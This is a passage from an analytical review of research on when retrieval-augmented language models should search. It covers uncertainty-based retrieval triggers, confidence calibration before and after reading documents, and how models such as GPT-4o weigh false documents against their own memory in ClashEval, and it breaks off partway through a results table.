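Eight of the 35 methods are published systems: FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR, Adaptive-RAG, IRCoT and three versions of Rowen. Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and repeated searches. IRCoT searches after each step of its reasoning until it has an answer. The three versions of Rowen check whether answers agree across English and Chinese, across different models, or both. The other 27 are general measures of uncertainty, such as the mean entropy of the answer's tokens.

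The test uses 500 questions from each of six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD ask for a single fact, while those in 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue are multi-hop, meaning they require combining several facts.

To turn an uncertainty measure into a trigger, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from it whether the closed-book answer is right. If the prediction is "wrong", the system retrieves once and answers again. They measured three things:

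- **Answer accuracy:** the share of replies that contain the reference answer.
- **Cost:** the average number of calls to the model and to the retriever per question.
- **Self-knowledge:** how well a method's signal predicts whether the closed-book answer is right, given mainly as AUROC.

### The gap to a perfect trigger

In this table, the "best measure" is whichever of the 27 uncertainty measures scored highest on that question set. The perfect trigger retrieves only when the closed-book answer is wrong. The figures are percentages, except those in brackets, which are searches per 100 questions.

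| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best measure | Perfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 (81) | 60.8 (55) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 (96) | 36.0 (82) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 (28) | 73.6 (36) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 (98) | 50.0 (68) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (99) | 46.0 (71) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 (99) | 16.4 (89) |

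On Natural Questions, a perfect trigger would gain 11.2 points over always retrieving, and the best measure gains 1.6. On TriviaQA, where never retrieving is the better fixed policy, the best measure gains 2.6 of a possible 10.0 points. The best measure gains at most one point on the other datasets, and on MuSiQue it does slightly worse than never retrieving.

Even these gains are probably overstated. The lead of 1.6 points on Natural Questions is eight questions out of 500, and the standard deviation of each score is about two points. Chance differences between two policies tested on the same questions will be smaller than that, but picking the best of 27 measures on each dataset favours those that scored well by chance. For example, CCP, the best measure on TriviaQA, only matches always retrieving on Natural Questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried several kinds of classifier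 for each measure and reported the best result. When they averaged over classifiers instead, the plain mean of the token probabilities ranked first for accuracy.

### Good answers from poor triggers

DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of all the methods on TriviaQA (66.6%) and 2WikiMultihopQA (45.6%), but its signal barely predicted whether the closed-book answer was right. The table gives the AUROCs.

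| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

This comparison is a little unfair to DRAGIN, which decides whether the next few words need a search rather than whether a whole answer is right. Still, its accuracy must come largely from something other than how well it times its searches. It averaged two to three searches per question and wrote a new query for each, which helps when the second fact depends on the first. The uncertainty measures allowed only one search, which held their best score on 2WikiMultihopQA to 38.4%, about seven points below DRAGIN's. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups of methods as comparable on multi-hop questions,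 which understates the gap on this dataset.

SeaKR has the opposite problem on TriviaQA. Its AUROC of 0.78 is the best in the comparison, but it treated every question as one the model couldn't answer and averaged 1.00 searches per question, even though the model answered 63.6% of the questions correctly from memory. A better threshold could have avoided many of these searches without changing the signal.

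On 2WikiMultihopQA, SeaKR's AUROC fell to 0.37, which means that the model tended to be more uncertain on the questions it got right. Retrieving when uncertainty was low would have worked better there. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may carry limited information about complex questions, but a signal without information would score about 0.5.

Rowen made by far the most model calls, 29 to 80 per question, yet its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.51. Its 49.4% on Natural Questions also overstates its performance. Only 0.2% of its replies matched the reference exactly, so it probably wrote long replies, which have more chances to contain the right answer.

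The uncertainty measures took at most two model calls per question, one for the closed-book answer and one more after a search. This count seems to leave out the extra answers that some measures have to sample. Lexical similarity, for instance, compares the wording of several sampled answers, but its count of 1.6 calls per question on Natural Questions includes only the closed-book answer and one call for each of an average of 0.58 searches. The entropy measures don't need extra answers.

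### Why the measures almost always search on multi-hop questions

On the three multi-hop datasets, the five measures that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined most closely triggered retrieval on 90–100% of questions. Their accuracy was therefore almost the same as that of always retrieving, but they required nearly twice as many model calls.

The signals carry some information on these sets, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.70, but they are hard to use because the model is so often wrong. Suppose it answers 11% of questions correctly from memory, and a signal divides them into a confident half with 17% right and an unsure half with 5% right. The AUROC is about 0.65, but "wrong" is the better prediction for both halves, so a classifier that makes the likelier prediction sends every question to the retriever. The real classifiers behaved much like this. On HotpotQA, always predicting "wrong" would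 be correct 71% of the time, and the five measures were correct 72–73% of the time.

On MuSiQue, searching once for every question lowered accuracy from 10.6% to 10.0%. A trigger should search when r, the chance of a correct answer with a search, exceeds p, the chance without one. Since r averages only 10%, a question with p = 0.17 may well be better answered without a search. The classifiers don't compare r with p, because they are trained only to predict whether the closed-book answer is right.

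### Moving a trigger to new questions

In practice, the questions a system receives may differ from those used to tune its trigger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on each question set and tested them on all the others. Accuracy typically fell by less than 4% of its original value, which they regard as strong robustness.

But on Natural Questions, a trigger that searched every time would also pass this test, because always retrieving scores 49.6%, a relative drop of only 3.1% from the best measure's 51.2%. The transferred triggers did tend to search more often. Their predictions about the closed-book answer lost more accuracy, with some large drops and no improvements.

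Measures based on hidden states were among the most sensitive to the choice of classifier, and they generally ranked below the others on both accuracy and AUROC. This is another reason to be cautious about retrieval triggers based on activations.

### Is ignorance the right target?

The perfect trigger in this comparison searches whenever the closed-book answer is wrong. That gives the highest accuracy a single optional search can reach, but most of its searches don't correct the answer. On Natural Questions, it searches on 55% of questions and raises accuracy from 44.6% to 60.8%, so only 16.2% of the questions go from wrong to right. On the other 39%, the answer is still wrong after the search. A trigger that could predict which searches would correct the answer would reach the same 60.8% with less than a third of the searches. On MuSiQue, this second trigger would search on 6% of questions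 instead of 89%.

*When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026) therefore scores each search as beneficial (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). It separately evaluates how well a signal ranks searches by this score and whether the chosen threshold keeps to a search budget on new questions.

Another way to test a trigger is to compare it with random allocation, which searches on the same number of questions but picks them by chance. A trigger can look good simply because it searches often where retrieval helps, or rarely where it does harm, and random allocation gets the same credit for that. *KBM* (2024) already used this baseline for the retrieval decisions of several models. Dong and colleagues express a trigger's advantage as a covariance:

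accuracy of trigger − accuracy of random allocation = Cov(S, D)

S is 1 if the trigger searches on a question and 0 otherwise. D is the change in correctness that searching would cause, which can be +1, 0 or −1. Suppose a trigger searches on half the questions, and searching would add 30 percentage points to accuracy on that half and 10 on the rest. The trigger gains 0.5 × 30 = 15 points over never retrieving. Searching on a random half would gain 0.5 × 20 = 10 points on average, since 20 is the average gain over all questions, so the other 5 points come from the trigger's choice of questions.

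### Stated confidence against random allocation

Sah and colleagues ran this comparison with three commercial models, which the service they used labelled GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 500 questions from each of the same six sets. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages from a small collection and asked the model again. Tuning on separate questions gave a threshold of 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for the other two, so the system kept the provisional answers of those two only when their confidence was 1.

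The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Passage and token counts are averages per question.

| Policy | F1 | Passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Random allocation | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Confidence trigger | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Better of the two fixed policies on each question | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

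The confidence trigger beat random allocation by 0.024 on average and did better in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. It fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28.2% more tokens, because every question required a provisional answer first. It was statistically significantly better than always retrieving in only two combinations and significantly worse in one.

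The 17 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Sah and colleagues built the random allocation from the saved answers of the two fixed policies but ran the confidence trigger separately with its own prompts, a mismatch they acknowledge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5 searched on all 500 questions, just as it would under always retrieving, yet the trigger scored 0.015 higher than that policy, and this counts as one of the 17 wins. Over all six sets, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions and gained 0.016 on average over always retrieving, the same as the average gain for the three models together. Something other than choosing the right questions must have raised the GPT-5.5 scores, and it may have raised the others too.

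A second result avoids this problem because it uses only the stated confidence and the answers from the two fixed policies. Using low confidence to predict which questions retrieval would improve gave an AUROC of 0.628. The individual models ranged from 0.588 to 0.633, so the signal is real but modest.

The confidences were also far too high. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 0.849, while 36.4% of answers matched the reference exactly. Exact matching is strict, so it overstates the gap, but a threshold of 1.0 would make little sense for a well-calibrated model.

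### Rationing searches, avoiding harm and choosing how much to read

Dong and colleagues examined when confidence is worth using. They let a system read zero, one or five passages per question and capped the average number it read. Under each cap, they compared a confidence trigger with the best simple policy, which read either a fixed number of passages or a random mixture of two fixed numbers. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer.

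The tests used Qwen3 8B with two document sources. One was a small pool of candidate passages for each question, which usually contained the answer, and the other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The rescue and harm rates were measured with five passages, and the gains are in percentage points over the best simple policy.

| Questions and source | Rescue | Harm | Gain, cap of 0.5 passages | Gain, cap of 2 passages | Gain at equal time, cap of 2 |
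|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pools | 33.7% | 3.7% | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, pools | 44.3% | 2.1% | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 14.7% | 13.2% | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 16.9% | 8.4% | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |

With a cap of half a passage per question, some questions must be answered without retrieval, and confidence helps decide which. The trigger won in all seven main settings, which included a third question set and a larger model. At higher caps, a system can retrieve for every question, so a trigger helps mainly by skipping searches that would spoil a right answer. Such cases are rare in the pools and much more common on Wikipedia, but the Natural Questions result shows that a high harm rate doesn't guarantee a gain.

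The model's confidence was a poor guide to how many passages to read. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence distinguished those it helped from those it harmed with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the range was 0.44 to 0.58. The retriever's similarity scores did better on this second step in two of the pool settings, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.61. In the pools, reading two or three passages for every question worked at least as well as using the trigger.

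Dong and colleagues also converted the confidence scores into calibrated probabilities. On TriviaQA, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.334 to 0.061. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so, as expected, it changed none of the decisions in the 50 combinations of setting and signal they checked.

### The time a closed-book answer takes

The last column of the table charges the trigger for the closed-book answer it generates on every question. On the TriviaQA pools, that answer takes 107 milliseconds, while retrieving and reading one passage takes 146. If skipped questions are about as slow as the rest, a trigger that chooses between zero and one passage saves time only if

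share of questions skipped > 107 / 146 ≈ 73%

With a cap of two passages, the trigger there skipped retrieval for only 19% of questions. Spending the same time on passages for more questions would have given better answers. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the trigger skipped retrieval for 61% of questions and kept most of its gain, because a closed-book answer often replaced a slower one that used documents.

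Two other settings still showed a gain at equal time, both with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Wikipedia. The larger gain, on Natural Questions with a cap of two passages, depends on the scoring method. Before adjusting for time, the trigger led by 3.5 points when a reply only had to contain the reference answer, and by 0.6 points under exact matching.

These times come from a system that handles one question at a time, so a service that handles many at once would have a different break-even point. Its operator would also need labelled questions to set the threshold. On the TriviaQA pools with a cap of two passages, a trigger tuned on 60 questions did 0.9 points worse than the best simple policy, and one tuned on 960 did 1.0 point better.

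## Confidence before and after reading documents: medical questions

A retrieval trigger uses the model's confidence before the model has read any documents. Once documents are in the prompt, the model gives a new answer with a new confidence. A system that chooses between sources, or warns users about doubtful answers, depends on the second confidence, and reading can make that confidence either more or less accurate.

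### Predicting success in advance

Much of the hope that models can judge their own knowledge comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, so the result depends partly on the format.

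They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were right as the training target. P(IK) is therefore a direct estimate of p, the chance of a right answer from memory.

The table shows how well a 52-billion-parameter predictor did after training on trivia alone and after training on all four tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

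| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, trivia only | Brier, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

In the arithmetic row, a predictor trained only on trivia ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were poor until it was also trained on arithmetic. Such a signal is better suited to deciding when to retrieve than to deciding which source to trust.

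P(IK) also rose when the prompt included source material that addressed a trivia question, although the predictor was trained only on questions without such material. With a document in the prompt, P(IK) estimates r, the chance of a right answer after retrieval, so it should rise when the document is useful. The rise may be too large or too small, though, because the table gives reason to doubt that the probabilities stay accurate on inputs unlike the training questions.

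### Calibration after post-training

Most of these results come from models trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions and to produce replies that people rate highly, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. They suggest that RLHF training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature adjustment, with T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The adjustment raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2.5, a 98% to 2% split between two options would become about 83% to 17%.

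With two options, this adjustment keeps questions in the same order of confidence, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that changing the temperature can't undo. In Qi and colleagues' comparison of search agents, three of the trained agents ranked answerable questions slightly worse than the untrained model did, which hints at such damage.

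### When a model almost always reports certainty

Overconfidence needn't harm a retrieval trigger with an adjustable threshold, but some systems just ask the model whether it is certain and search if it isn't. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five models, all now obsolete. Each model answered questions and labelled each answer certain or uncertain. The table below shows the results on Natural Questions, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

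| Model | Right answers | Answers labelled uncertain | Wrong answers labelled uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 26.3% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.9% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 40.0% | 19.0% | 25.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 38.5% | 29.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 18.9% | 28.2% |

Vicuna was wrong on almost three quarters of the questions and labelled only 2.8% of its answers uncertain. Ni and colleagues left it out of their adaptive retrieval test because it would rarely have retrieved documents.

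The model rarely labeled its answers "uncertain", but about 96% of the answers it did label that way were wrong, compared with 74% overall. Because the label has only two values, there is no threshold to raise, so the only way to get more searches is to change the prompt or the model.

ChatGPT labelled more of its wrong answers as uncertain than GPT-3.5 Instruct did, while answering slightly fewer questions correctly. Ni and colleagues suggest that extra training on dialogue may have caused both differences. If so, post-training would have helped ChatGPT flag its wrong answers, but comparing two commercial models can't isolate the cause.

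They then tried several cautionary prompts. One, called Punish, warned the model that it would be punished for a wrong answer labelled certain. For Llama 2, this raised the share of uncertain labels on Natural Questions from 16.8% to 69.2% and lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 22.8%. For GPT-3.5 Instruct, the share of uncertain labels rose only from 19.0% to 24.1%. Another prompt, which challenged the model's answer, led Llama 2 to label far too many of its answers uncertain (97.4%).

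Ni and colleagues measure "alignment", the share of answers whose label matches whether they are right. Punish raised Llama 2's alignment from 43.5% to 71.4%. This is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because with accuracy at 22.8%, labelling every answer uncertain would have scored 77.2%.

A comparison with random allocation is more informative. The next table covers Llama 2 on 500 sampled questions, with one passage from a neural retriever. Llama 2 scored 53.4% when it always retrieved. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

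| Prompt | Share searched | Score without documents | Score with trigger | Random allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.6% | 35.2% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Punish | 71.4% | 27.6% | 52.2% | 46.0% |
| Punish, and explain the answer | 51.8% | 31.6% | 49.4% | 42.9% |

The trigger beat random allocation with all three prompts, and by a larger margin with the cautionary ones. Some of that increase is expected, because a trigger that searches on 15% of questions has little room to beat random allocation. No prompt matched always retrieving, but the Punish prompt came within 1.2 points of it with 29% fewer searches.

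Most of GPT-4's improvement came from being asked to explain its answers, which raised its score without documents from 59.2% to 66.6%. Searching on 20.8% of questions added only 2.2 points, for a score of 68.8%, compared with 69.8% for always retrieving.

Ni and colleagues gave three of the models either a passage containing the right answer or the same passage with the answer replaced by "Tom". The models relied on the passages less when they had labelled their own answers certain before reading, but they relied heavily on them overall, even on the altered ones. "Tom" is an absurd answer to many questions, so these models weren't doing much to check whether the answer was plausible.

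### When a rise in confidence is justified

Suppose a model answers from memory, with 40% confidence, that posting a letter costs 73 cents. After reading a page that gives the price as 78 cents, it answers 78 cents with 90% confidence. If nine out of ten such pages are right and the model has no other clue, the rise is justified, even when the page turns out to be wrong. If only six out of ten are right, 90% is 30 points too high.

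A model's confidence after reading therefore includes an assumption about the context prior. The same model could be well calibrated on an encyclopedia and badly overconfident on forum posts, even if it reads both the same way.

Experimenters can separate the cases by choosing the documents themselves. A document with the right answer should raise confidence roughly as much as it raises accuracy, and an unrelated document should change neither. False documents are harder to judge, because a convincing one may contain no sign that it is false. But if the prompt also contains a correct passage, the two contradict each other, and confidence should fall.

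### Right and unrelated documents on medical questions

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran this kind of test on medical questions with five models: Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters), PMC-LLaMA (13 billion), and Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and MEDITRON (70 billion each). PMC-LLaMA and MEDITRON had extra training on medical text.

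All the questions were multiple-choice. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option as a share of the total for all the options:

P(option i) = exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_j)

where v_i is the log-probability of option i. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, its confidence in the first is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. The calculation ignores the other 60% of the probability, which went to text that isn't one of the options.

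For the controlled test, Ozaki and colleagues used 2,206 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, each with a written explanation of the right answer. They gave the model no document, the explanation alone, the explanation with two unrelated documents, or three unrelated documents. The unrelated documents came from other questions and didn't contain the right answer. The table shows accuracy, with the calibration error (ECE) in brackets, when the documents came before the question.

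| Model | No document | Explanation | Explanation + 2 unrelated | 3 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 51.5% (0.05) | 86.1% (0.06) | 85.0% (0.07) | 51.8% (0.32) |
| PMC-LLaMA | 38.1% (0.16) | 32.7% (0.01) | 31.6% (0.01) | 27.0% (0.04) |
| MEDITRON | 35.5% (0.07) | 67.7% (0.18) | 54.0% (0.08) | 36.0% (0.09) |
| Llama 2 | 38.3% (0.02) | 72.6% (0.22) | 75.3% (0.25) | 32.1% (0.08) |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.0% (0.20) | 20.9% (0.14) | 20.9% (0.14) | 20.9% (0.14) |

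For every model, the errors without documents match those for the full MedMCQA set of 4,183 questions to two decimals, so the no-documents column may cover more questions than the others.

Phi-3.5's rise in confidence was justified. The explanation raised its accuracy by about 35 points and left its calibration error almost unchanged, so its confidence must have risen by a similar amount.

Llama 2 gained just as much accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so its average confidence with the explanation was between 51% and 95%. Even 51% would be an increase, but the ECE doesn't show whether confidence rose too little or too much. A system that used this confidence to arbitrate would give the document's answer too little weight in the first case and too much in the second.

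Unrelated documents harmed Phi-3.5's calibration the most. Its accuracy stayed at 52%, but its calibration error rose to 0.32. When the documents were placed between the question and the options, accuracy fell to 39% and the error reached 0.42. At least some of that error must come from overconfidence. Confidence in the best of four options is never below 25%, so a model that was only underconfident could have an error of at most 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14.

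Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the 70-billion-parameter models could recognise irrelevant documents and keep their confidence steady. This is hard to accept for Llama 2, which lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy, depending on where the documents were placed, and whose error rose from 0.02 to between 0.08 and 0.12.

### Better calibration from a broken model

When Llama 3.1 received documents, its calibration error fell, but its accuracy also fell, from 59% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was nearly the same whether the documents explained the answer or were unrelated to it. The most likely explanation is a technical fault, such as a prompt that led the model to choose the same letter every time.

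The medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, show the same pattern. Here the documents came from ordinary searches of medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, in 32 combinations of retriever and settings. Without documents, Llama 3.1 scored 72.6% with a calibration error of 0.32. In 30 of the 32 combinations, its accuracy fell to 32–33% and its calibration error to about 0.25. In the other two, accuracy held at 73% and the error was 0.34. Ozaki and colleagues count Llama 3.1 as the model that became better calibrated with retrieval on MMLU, but it improved only in the combinations where its accuracy fell by more than half.

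PMC-LLaMA is a milder case. With the explanation in its prompt, it had the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.01, but answered a third of the questions correctly. A model that does little better than guessing can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is equally low, so calibration error is hard to interpret without accuracy.

Retrieval made calibration worse on MMLU for most of the other models. On MedQA, another set of exam questions, it cut Phi-3.5's calibration error from 0.30 to between 0.06 and 0.14. These results don't support a general rule about how retrieved documents affect calibration.

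### False passages beside a right one

None of the documents in the controlled medical test argued for a wrong answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured models' stated confidence when documents did argue for one. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of general questions.

With three passages from an ordinary search, the models' average calibration errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, so their stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. Their AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.68, which means their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were correct.

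For a controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The added passages supported a wrong answer, covered the right topic without giving the answer, or were unrelated to the question.

Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration the most. The average error rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 35.1% for a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. But average confidence stayed about the same as with the right passage alone. The models were given contradictory passages and made more mistakes, so their confidence should have dropped.

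The other two kinds of passage raised average confidence, although they contained nothing that could help. The rise was most clearly unjustified for completely unrelated text, which also lowered AUROC by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7% for the other model, so recalibrating the scores wouldn't fully fix the problem.

These models are small, and larger ones may handle contradictions better. The stated confidence of the commercial models Sah and colleagues tested was also far too high, but they measured it before retrieval, so their figures don't show how those models respond to a false page.

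Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, in which it judged the passages before answering. Calibration error fell by 10.9% on the type of question used for training and by 8.0% on other types. They chose the training examples to fit a set of rules. One debatable rule is that if any retrieved passage supports a wrong answer, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without documents.

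This rule is sensible when the model's memory is good. But suppose one page lists the price of posting a letter as 78 cents, another lists it as 82, and the model's answer from memory is an outdated 73. The rule would revert to 73, when checking the dates on the two pages might have shown which price was current.

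## Choosing a source by token probability: ClashEval

Outside a training set, retrieved documents aren't labeled true or false, so a system needs another way to choose between a document and the model's memory. One option is to answer the question twice, with and without the document, and keep the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this rule on a benchmark where the correct answer is sometimes only in the document and sometimes only in the model's memory. Unlike on NQSwap, a system can't score well on this benchmark just by ignoring every document.

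### Documents with altered answers

ClashEval has 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, personal names and locations, although the paper's counts for these six domains add up to 1,278. GPT-4o wrote each question from a real page, and the researchers then made several versions of the page, changing the answer by a different amount in each. They multiplied doses, records and figures from the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and locations slightly, significantly or comically. Miami, for example, might become Fort Lauderdale, the invented city of Marisole, or Miameme.

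One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The source page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer after reading |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's prior knowledge was enough for it to reject 300 mg, but it accepted 45 mg just as it accepted the correct 30 mg. The benchmark's main scores cover only conflicts where exactly one source is right, so only the unaltered row counts towards them. In the other four rows, the document and the model's memory are both wrong.

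The reference answer in another of the paper's examples looks wrong. It gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would mean an average speed of about 730 km/h.

### What the models did unaided

All six models are obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table's first two columns of figures cover cases where only the closed-book answer was right, and the next two cover cases where only the document was right.

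| Model | Kept right memory | Followed false document | Followed right document | Kept wrong memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
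| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

The remaining answers matched neither source. GPT-4o replaced a right answer with a false one from the document 60.8% of the time, about twice as often as Claude Opus. Each of the six models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right.

The paper also lists GPT-4o's "context bias" as 30.4%, which seems to contradict the 60.8%. The paper's written definition covers only cases where the closed-book answer is right, so it should give at least 60.8%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but every bias figure is half the matching rate in the table, allowing for rounding, and every accuracy is the average of the two "right" columns. They must have pooled the two kinds of conflict with equal weight and divided by the total number of cases.

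With that weighting, a model would score 50% by either always copying the document or always answering from memory. Llama 3 did no better than 50%, and GPT-4o beat 50% by 11.5 points.

The models copied from documents partly because the standard prompt told them to "use the following pieces of retrieved context". GPT-4 followed documents less often when a looser prompt invited it to apply its own judgement. Instructions still have a large effect on newer models. Jeripity Venkata found that five of them followed a false sentence nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but 6–71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. With no instruction either way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. His test isn't directly comparable with ClashEval, because it includes questions the models couldn't answer from memory, but his results don't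 suggest that newer models resist false text better.

Wu and colleagues also added four similar documents to the prompt. GPT-4o then followed the false answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% in a matching run with one document, and its pooled accuracy rose from about 63% to 70%. Claude Opus's pooled accuracy fell from about 75% to 70%, mainly because it followed correct documents less often (77.8% instead of 90.1%). The extra text seems to weaken the influence of any single document, whether or not it is correct.

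### How implausible the document is

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* had reported that models readily accept coherent, convincing evidence that contradicts their memory. ClashEval measured how this changes as the evidence becomes less convincing. Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the true one. At the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus followed false documents about 30% less than GPT-4o.

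This is a sensible way to weigh a document. A page that recommends ten times the usual dose is probably wrong, and a model can recognise that without being sure of the exact figure. But it only protects against errors that put a value far from what the model expects, and outdated pages and misprints are often off by a little. It can also count against a correct page. If the price of posting a letter had doubled, the new price would look implausible to a model that remembered the old one.

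The comical alterations are an imperfect test, because some of the apparent resistance to absurd documents may come from clues to the correct answer in the documents themselves. When asked for the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv from memory. Given a page that said "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which is correct. This differs from its closed-book answer, so it probably worked out the original name from the distorted one or from the rest of the page.

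### Following the document less when confident

Wu and colleagues had token probabilities for three of the six models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For these, they computed a probability for the closed-book answer from the average log-probability of its tokens, and compared it with how often the model later followed the document.

Models followed the document less often when their closed-book probability was higher. The slope of this relationship ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the model and domain. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the rate of following the document by 27 percentage points at a slope of −0.45 and by 6 points at a slope of −0.1.

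ClashEval describes the models as "calibrated" to defer when they are less certain, which is a loose use of the word. The slopes show only that models defer less when they are more confident, not that they defer the right amount, and GPT-4o still gave up most of its right answers.

### Two rules for choosing

The model's own choices may use its confidence too little, so the researchers made the comparison explicit. Let m be the mean token probability of the closed-book answer and d that of the answer the model gives with the document in its prompt. The first rule, token probability correction, is

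keep the closed-book answer if m > d

and otherwise return the answer given with the document.

Comparing m and d directly favours the document because their distributions are very different. Closed-book probabilities spread widely between 0 and 1, while probabilities with a document cluster near 1. A model that copies "45 mg" from a page can be almost certain of the next token because the page states the dose clearly, even if the dose is wrong.

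The second rule compares percentiles. If F_m and F_d give the share of closed-book and document-based probabilities that fall below a value, the rule is

keep the closed-book answer if F_m(m) > F_d(d)

Suppose GPT-4o gives its 20 mg answer a probability of 0.80 and, after reading the unaltered page, gives 30 mg a probability of 0.97 (both numbers are invented). The first rule picks 30 mg. But 0.80 might be higher than 75% of closed-book probabilities, while 0.97 is higher than only 40% of the probabilities with documents. The percentile rule would then wrongly keep 20 mg. With the same four numbers on a question where the model's memory was right and the page false, only the percentile rule would choose correctly.

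The error columns below use the pooled denominator, so doubling them gives the rate within each kind of conflict.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy | Wrongly followed document | Wrongly kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
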